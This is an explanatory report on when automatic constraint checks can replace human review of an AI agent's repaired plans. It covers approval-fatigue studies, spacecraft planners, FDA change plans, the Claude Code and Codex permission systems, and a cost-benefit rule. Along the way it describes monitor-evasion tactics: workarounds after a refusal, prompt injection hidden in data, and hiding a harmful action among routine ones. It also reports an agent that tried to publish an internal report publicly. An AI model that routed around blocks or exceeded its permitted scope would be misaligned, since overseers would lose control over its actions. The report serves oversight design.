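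Developers who inspected diffs, which show what the agent changed in the code, less often approved four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that inspecting diffs made them more careful. Still, it makes sense to show administrators what a repair changes when asking them to approve it.

Based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission systems keep a user's boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. Approved constraints are designed to do this. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, if the administrator refuses an unverified deletion, the agent shouldn't be able to propose the same deletion through a script. Salerno and colleagues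 warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, which is another reason not to turn them into permanent rules automatically.

### Rules in advance or approval of each action

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In its experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

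One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Approval rate when asked about overreach | Prompts per person | Total time |
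|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 60% | 40% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 54% | 46% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 40% | 67% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules provided the weakest protection, even though they were in plain English rather than formulas. The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

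Yan can't explain why this group approved more of what it saw. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Some people joined the group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control didn't reliably show how well protected they were.

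In this simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, but just 10 of the 35 people in the group chose it. The others didn't know what the assistant would later try to do, so they understandably avoided an absolute rule. Yan suggests showing people typical actions a rule would cover before they choose it, which is similar to using example traces.

The migration's deletion rule is more like "never" than "ask" because it rules out in advance any deletion without verification, so its protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention on Saturday night. But when the agent can't find a permitted repair and asks the administrator to relax a constraint, the administrator faces the same kind of prompt that Yan's participants usually approved.

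Yan's categories were much broader than an ordering rule, and the participants reviewed single actions, not repaired plans. Researchers have hardly compared the two kinds of review directly. Siu and colleagues' 45% and Anthropic's 13.6% can't replace that comparison, because the first measures answers to logic puzzles and the second measures refusals of a planted command.

A fair experiment would give two groups the same task and the same set of repairs, some of them harmful. One group would approve constraints before anything failed, and a program would check the repairs against them. The other group would read each repair as it arrived. The researchers would count the harmful repairs each method let through, the good ones it blocked, and the time people spent. To reflect real use, they would have to test the second group on their fiftieth repair as well as their first.

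## Approved limits in spacecraft, medical devices and coding agents

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but people in three fields already approve limits and allow changes within them. Spacecraft planners most closely resemble the migration agent because they change a plan while carrying it out.

### Earth Observing-1

Earth Observing-1 was a NASA satellite that took images of the Earth. In 2003, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began testing software that let it change its own schedule, as Sherwood, Chien and colleagues describe in *Operating the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*. They hoped to get much more science from the satellite by having it choose which data to send home and where to look next. The software worked in a cycle:

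1. Programs on board searched new images for features such as volcanic activity, flooding, ice formation and clouds.
2. When they found something interesting, they requested more observations.
3. A planner called CASPER fitted the requests into a detailed schedule that obeyed a long list of spacecraft and mission constraints.
4. Separate execution software ran the commands and checked constraints again just before each one.

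The engineers had reviewed and tested the models that described the satellite's activities and constraints, instead of requiring someone on the ground to approve each new schedule. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2004) report in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* that the engineers also had experience with this kind of planning, because CASPER's core came from a planner already used on the ground.

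The constraints needed checking twice because the planner could only predict the spacecraft's state. Suppose a camera's cover must close before the satellite turns. CASPER can schedule the closing first, but the cover might jam. A check just before the turn can use the cover's actual position. Zhu and Wang's system checks protected actions again before execution for the same reason. But if both checks rely on the same model and it leaves out the cover, neither will stop the satellite from turning with the cover open.

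The engineers reported several anomalies during flight tests and described how the software responded to each one and how they kept it from happening again. So people still had to investigate failures and correct the software, even though they didn't approve each schedule.

The software flew for more than 12 years, whereas an earlier JPL system, Remote Agent, controlled the Deep Space One probe for only 48 hours. The software's long record is good evidence that a planner can work within approved constraints on a real spacecraft, although we can't tell from it how many bad plans the checks stopped.

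### The Perseverance rover

On Mars, the main problem is that operators can't predict how long the rover's activities will take or how cold it will be. They therefore used to plan cautiously, so if an activity might take 60 minutes, they set aside the full hour. If it took 40, the rover could sit idle for the other 20. JPL (2024) describes this as leaving resources unused and limiting the rover unnecessarily.

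Perseverance's onboard planner lets the rover adjust its own schedule. The planner has information about the battery, equipment preheating, data volume and when each activity may run. It can respond when an activity fails, ends early or runs late, and it manages when the rover sleeps. Scientists and engineers request the activities, so the planner mostly determines whether and when they happen.

Engineers at JPL started developing this system in 2016 and began the main test campaign in October 2021. It entered primary operations on 5 October 2023, as Parjan and Gaines (2024) report in *In OBP We Trust*. The rover began relying on the planner after about seven years of work, including two years of testing.

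*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days. It had carried out over 12,000 activities, including drives totalling more than 20 kilometres. That averages about 30 activities and a little under two Martian days per plan, so people on Earth made new decisions often, even though they didn't approve each adjustment in between.

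The benefits are less certain. Before the planner entered service, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* predicted that it could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete certain science campaigns in 25% fewer days. Chien's totals show that the rover depends on the planner, but they don't test the prediction because they don't compare the planner with the old way of working.

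### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for some future changes to a medical device's software before making them. This is useful for devices that use AI, since a manufacturer may want to retrain the software as more data becomes available. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the application to sell the device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) calls these changes "pre-authorized".

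The plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose a company sells software that detects broken bones in X-rays. Its change control plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, but only if the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. The company could then release a version that meets this and the plan's other conditions to hospitals without a new application. The plan would not cover adding the ability to detect lung cancer.

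The company runs the tests itself, using the method the FDA has reviewed. The FDA's approval therefore covers the test as well as the kinds of change, whereas an approval for an AI agent may cover little of how the checker works. In the impact assessment, the company must also consider how a change could affect patients, which a numerical pass mark might miss.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a December 2024 version that was also labelled final. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current version covers all three main routes to market and includes a flowchart and example scenarios. It also explains when a change still needs a new submission, which returns the decision to the FDA.

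The comparison with plan repair is limited because the company is changing the device's software, not a plan that is already being carried out. The company can spend months testing a new version while hospitals continue to use the old one. The migration agent may have only a few hours, and some of its actions will already have changed the databases. The guidance only makes recommendations to manufacturers, so it provides no evidence of how often approved changes later harmed patients.

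### Claude Code

Claude Code has separate controls for what an action can reach, whether it needs permission, and whether the agent may start work on a plan. A sandbox restricts the files and network connections a running command can use. Permission rules can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the permission mode determines how Claude Code handles actions that no rule covers. In Manual mode, the user approves most edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, reviews many of these actions instead.

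Claude also has a plan mode, in which it normally can't edit files until the user approves a plan. The user can approve the plan and switch to auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or ask for more planning. Once the user approves, Claude leaves plan mode and starts work. Anthropic lists no new approval step if Claude later changes the plan. The user has to switch back to plan mode to review a new plan.

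Approving a plan in Claude Code therefore doesn't turn its steps into constraints. If the administrator approved *b, c, v, d* and chose to review edits by hand, they might notice the agent departing from the plan. In auto mode, the classifier would screen for actions that go beyond the request or seem dangerous, which isn't the same as checking them against the plan. A skipped verification could be hard to spot, because no single action would look wrong until the deletion.

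By default, the classifier blocks production migrations and the deletion of a database that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name. The user can also state a boundary in the conversation, such as "don't delete the old database until I've checked the copy". The classifier then blocks the deletion until the user lifts the boundary, even if Claude concludes that the copy is fine. This boundary is stricter than the administrator's deletion rule, which the agent can satisfy by running the verification tool.

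But Claude Code doesn't store these boundaries as rules. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, so a boundary can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee, but a rule that forbade the deletion command would stop the agent from finishing the migration even after a successful verification. Claude Code also supports hooks, which are user-supplied programs that can allow or block a tool call before it runs. A hook that kept a record of earlier calls could enforce the ordering rule, but someone would have to write it.

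When the classifier blocks an action, Claude can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This might suit a coding task, but the administrator would probably prefer the migration to stop.

In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, human testers refused 13.6% and the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it missed. This result strongly favours automatic review over tired users clicking through prompts. The classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

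In one incident at Anthropic, Claude repaired a plan badly. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. The repair would have served the original goal of sharing the report, but with the wrong people.

### Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar division in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. By default, Codex has no network access and can write only to its current workspace. It asks before going beyond these limits. It also asks before using an outside tool that is labelled destructive, but this check depends on the tool's developer labelling it correctly.

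Users can hand many of these decisions to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who reviews a request without widening the sandbox. The reviewer receives the exact action and a short version of the conversation. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The main agent then has to find a safer alternative or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the main agent's turn.

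The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still examines the retry. This limit is sensible because approving one deletion shouldn't permit similar deletions later.

Codex can also propose a plan before starting work. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, the command for entering plan mode isn't available while a task is running. OpenAI doesn't list a changed plan among the reasons for asking the user. A separate command attaches a lasting goal to the conversation, such as "Finish the migration and keep tests green". This resembles a goal condition, but it is ordinary text that the agent interprets, so it isn't equivalent to a program that compares the two databases.

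Auto-review runs only when the agent asks to cross a boundary. Codex could delete the old database without a review if it were a file in the workspace and the sandbox and rules allowed the command. OpenAI says that Auto-review isn't a deterministic guarantee of security.

Independent evidence on these systems is limited. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with attacks hidden in data that the agents read. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, since full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without extra safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode added. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

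### How close the coding agents come

| | Spacecraft planners | Medical devices | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people approve | Constraints, models and many of the requested activities | Planned changes and how to test them | A sandbox, permission rules and sometimes a plan |
| What checks a change | The onboard software | The manufacturer, using the reviewed method | The sandbox, rules, and a user or second model |
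| What returns the decision to people | A new planning cycle or an anomaly that needs investigation | A change that requires a new submission | A request for more access, a rule that requires approval, or repeated refusals |

The spacecraft and medical-device approvals cover a fairly narrow set of actions. Perseverance's planner can move a drive to a different time but can't write and run a new program. A coding agent can, so a command's name is a poor guide to what it will do. OpenAI recommends allowing specific commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than a whole programming language.

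A sandbox deals with this by limiting the consequences of the agent's actions. If the agent has no network access and can write to only one folder, any damage mostly stays in that folder, whatever program it runs. Codex also makes the folder's version history read-only by default, so the agent can't easily destroy the record needed to undo its changes. For many coding tasks, approving these limits works well without a list of permitted actions.

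It works less well for the migration because the agent has to reach two databases outside the folder. Codex's network rules can limit which servers the agent contacts, but copying records from a server and deleting them may use the same connection, so allowing the agent to copy records may also allow it to delete them.

Coding agents also lack a tested model of everything their commands might affect. JPL's engineers had a specific spacecraft to model, and a device manufacturer can test each new version before releasing it. The people who built Claude Code can't know how every company's databases are connected. Claude Code does check some facts, such as whether a folder contains unsaved work before running a command that could discard it. But its classifier mostly has to judge whether an action seems acceptable, so Anthropic reports error rates rather than a proof.

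The third difference is who has authority. The FDA is separate from the company that wants to change its device, whereas a developer can often set an agent's limits and then loosen them during the job. Organizations can prevent some of this by having administrators disable Claude Code's auto mode, or by setting company requirements in Codex, which take precedence over a user's own review policy. Claude also can't switch its permission mode in response to a chat request. These controls keep the agent from granting itself more freedom, but they don't specify who should decide whether a particular database may be deleted.

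An administrator could combine the existing tools into something closer to the migration contract. The sandbox would limit which servers the agent could reach, a hook would require verification before deletion, and a separate program would test the result. The administrator would then be approving constraints that still applied if the plan changed, rather than the starting plan and limits on the agent's next actions that they approve under the standard settings.

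## When a passed check can replace a fresh human review

Suppose the administrator has approved the strict deletion rule, the envelope and the goal condition, and has software that enforces them. The copy fails on Saturday night, the agent repairs its plan, and the repair passes the check. The agent could continue at once or wait for the administrator to read the new plan. Waiting makes sense only if the administrator is likely to notice something the checker missed and noticing it would be worth the delay.

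### Arguments for relying on the check

A checker with fixed rules returns the same result for the same repair every time, while reviewers often disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one labeled 45 safe. Real people might agree more, but two administrators could easily disagree about the same repair.

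However, a checker is less consistent if a language model supplies its inputs. Yan built a program that used a language model to label what each tool does, so that a user's rules could apply to the tool. The program classified ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. A checker can also be consistently wrong. The loose deletion rule would let an unverified second copy through in every migration, whereas a reviewer might catch it in some of them.

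The check is also fast. Zhu and Wang's usually takes milliseconds or less, so the agent could continue almost immediately on Saturday night. Anthropic reports that business users of Claude Code's auto mode ship about 25% more code changes than others, although they may have been more productive before adopting it.

A checker can examine the hundredth repair as closely as the first. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

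Finally, automatic checks save people's attention for difficult cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. These companies sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on fatigue supports them. Google DeepMind also expects attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose, or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

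### Arguments against

Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a passed check doesn't show that the approver would want the repair or that the model includes all the repair's effects. A reviewer may notice either problem even if no rule covers it. Mutation tests can expose many gaps in the constraints before anyone approves them, but only the kinds of gap that someone thought to test for.

New information is harder for a checker to handle. The administrator may have approved the migration on Friday because the copying tool had always worked. After the tool loses records on Saturday, they might prefer to postpone the job, even though the repair breaks no constraint. An operator could set up Zhu and Wang's system to suspend the agent after a failed copy, but probably wouldn't anticipate the company's lawyers needing the old database for a court case.

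The administrator could stop the agent as soon as the lawyers called, without waiting for a review request. But the administrator would have to remember that the agent was running and know what it was about to do. The agent should therefore notify the administrator of every repair that passes, even when it doesn't wait for an answer.

### A decision rule

These arguments can be combined by comparing the expected benefit of a review with its cost. Let:

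- *p* be the chance that a proposed repair is bad
- *m* be the share of bad repairs that the check misses
- *r* be the share of those missed repairs that a reviewer would catch
- *L* be the loss if a bad repair goes ahead
- *c* be the cost of a review

Reviewing a repair that has passed is worthwhile when

*p* × *m* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 5% of repairs are bad, the check misses 20% of those, a reviewer catches 40% of the bad repairs the check misses, and a bad repair costs $10,000. The expected benefit of a review is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $40 per repair, so a $15 review is worthwhile. If a bad repair costs only $1,000, the benefit falls to $4 and the agent should continue without a review. The review breaks even when a bad repair costs $3,750.

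The value *p* covers all proposed repairs, but the administrator reviews only those that pass the check. If the check rejects no good repairs, 96% of repairs in this example pass, and the benefit per review is about $42.

The cost of a review should include delays and any good repairs the reviewer refuses. If waiting until Sunday costs the company $200, the total cost is $215, and a review is worthwhile only for losses above $53,750. The rule also averages over many repairs, so a company that couldn't survive losing its customer records should pay for a review even when the average benefit is slightly below the cost.

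All the values in this example are made up, and changing them can easily change the result. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If the administrator caught only that share of the repairs the check missed, the review would be worth $13.60, just less than it costs.

People may also disagree about what counts as a bad repair, which makes *p* hard to estimate. In Yan's experiment, the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this as overreach because the task didn't include a call, but 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action allowed it.

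### When the reviewer and the checker make the same mistakes

In the decision rule, *r* is the reviewer's success rate on the repairs that the check misses. This can be very different from their success rate on bad repairs in general. Suppose there are 100 bad repairs, of which the check catches 80. Each reviewer in this table would catch 60 of the 100:

| Reviewer | Caught among the 80 | Caught among the other 20 | Benefit per repair |
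|---|---|---|---|
| Notices only what the checker notices | 60 | 0 | $0 |
| Makes errors unrelated to the checker's | 48 | 12 | $60 |
| Notices everything the checker misses | 40 | 20 | $100 |

The administrator may make many of the same errors as the checker. If they wrote the constraints while picturing *b, c, v, d*, they may overlook the same things in a repair that they left out of the constraints. They may also read less carefully after seeing "passed" because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

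A colleague who knows the databases but didn't write the constraints would probably find more of the missed problems. The company could also ask reviewers to record their opinion before they see the verdict. A second language model may add little as the reviewer if it reads the same description of the plan and misunderstands it in the same way.

### Reviewing less to catch more

Each review can also make later ones less careful. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first and then tires:

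reliability after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and to 20% after 65. In this case, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Sending only the 64% of actions that seemed riskiest let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Both figures are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions that the automatic guard judged poorly.

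The simulation also included an attacker who hides one harmful action among many routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, hiding the harmful action among 50 routine ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the formula to real people. Still, the same reasoning shows when selective review is better. With the values in the decision rule, about one in every 100 passed repairs is bad. Suppose a set of warning signs flags ten of the 100, and there is a 60% chance that the bad one is among them:

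| Repairs reviewed | Reviewer's catch rate | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, no fatigue | 40% | $4,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| All 100, with fatigue | 30% | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| The ten flagged | 40% | $2,400 | $150 | $2,250 |

Reviewing everything is slightly better if the reviewer never tires, but even moderate fatigue reverses the result.

### When to ask a person

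Existing guides suggest simple warning signs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what it may spend alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds actions that involve sensitive data. Approved constraints make some further signs available, because a program can compare the repair with the approved plan. In the decision rule, each sign suggests that one of the values has gone up:

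| Warning sign | Why a review is worth more | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| An action type that wasn't in the approved plan | The constraints may not cover it, so the check is more likely to miss a problem | The agent uses the overwrite tool |
| An irreversible step | The loss is greater because nobody can undo a mistake | The agent deletes the old database |
| A constraint that now holds vacuously | The repair may avoid a protection | *b, c, o* contains no deletion, so the deletion rule never applies |
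| A changed assumption | The approver might now decide differently | Another program starts writing to the old database |
| Most of the budget used | Repeated failures suggest a deeper problem, and little money is left to fix it | A repair brings spending to $39 of $50 |
| An indeterminate verdict | The repair hasn't passed | The plan has too many branches to check |

The sign for irreversible steps would flag every repair that completes the migration, because they all end with a deletion. It would be better to let the agent copy and verify overnight, and have the administrator inspect the new database just before the deletion. One review then covers all the earlier repairs, and the administrator can look at the actual result instead of a prediction. If *a* stands for the administrator's approval, the rule is

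G(*d* → (¬*c* S *a*))

The constraint requires an approval before every deletion and forbids any copying between the approval and the deletion, so the agent can't use an approval from before its latest repair. The approval has to come from a system that the agent can't control.

Before an agent's workflow runs, a program can check whether it includes steps for human approval. Dantas and colleagues describe one called AgentProof, which found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a policy about human approval.

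A warning at 75% of the $50 budget, or $37.50, would give the administrator time to act before the agent ran out of options. After spending $39, the agent has $11 left, but another copy and verification would cost $17.

Indeterminate verdicts reveal an error only when the checker marks the case as uncertain. In Yan's test of the program that labels tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the program had not marked most of its mistakes as uncertain. Doing so also raised the share of harmless tools unnecessarily blocked or sent to a person from 4% to 7%.

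### How strong the evidence is

The decision rule requires an estimate of how often checks miss bad repairs, and the research provides little basis for one. In May 2026, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases for a systematic review, which follows a fixed search procedure and records the reason for each exclusion. They screened 71 records and included 38 studies.

They then graded the evidence for nine principal claims with GRADE, a method from medicine that has four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim started at High and lost a level for each of these problems:

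- weaknesses in the studies, such as testing only one family of models
- conflicting results
- test conditions that differ from real use
- imprecise results, for example from a single study

Seven of the nine claims were rated Very Low, including the claim that runtime enforcement achieves perfect compliance in closed settings, which rests on two studies. The two claims rated Moderate are that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models write valid temporal-logic syntax over 90% of the time. None of the nine claims compares an automatic check with human review.

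A Very Low rating means the true figure is likely to be substantially higher or lower than the reported one. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and by that standard the two Moderate ratings would also drop a level.

The review also has weaknesses. One person chose the studies. Three of its authors screened the results of a repeated search in September and agreed well with one another, but they found 11 relevant papers that the review didn't include, ten of which were already available in May. They also judged three of the 38 included studies to be outside the review's scope.

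Such weak evidence doesn't make the decision rule useless. Suppose the check could miss anywhere from 5% to 50% of bad repairs, and the other values stay the same:

| Loss from a bad repair | Benefit of a $15 review | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1 to $10 | Continue without a review |
| $10,000 | $10 to $100 | Unclear |
| $100,000 | $100 to $1,000 | Review |

Better evidence would therefore matter most for medium-sized losses. Dantas and colleagues similarly advise companies to keep human approval for high-stakes decisions, partly because an agent that is blocked from unsafe actions doesn't reliably complete its task safely.

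### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some uses, the law also limits how far a company can rely on automatic checks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
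- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Human oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so approved constraints and automatic checks could form part of that oversight. They probably wouldn't be enough if nobody could understand the checks' results or stop the agent. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

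High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing people's credit. Moving customer records to a new database probably isn't high-risk, but using an agent that repairs its own plan for screening applicants could be.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.
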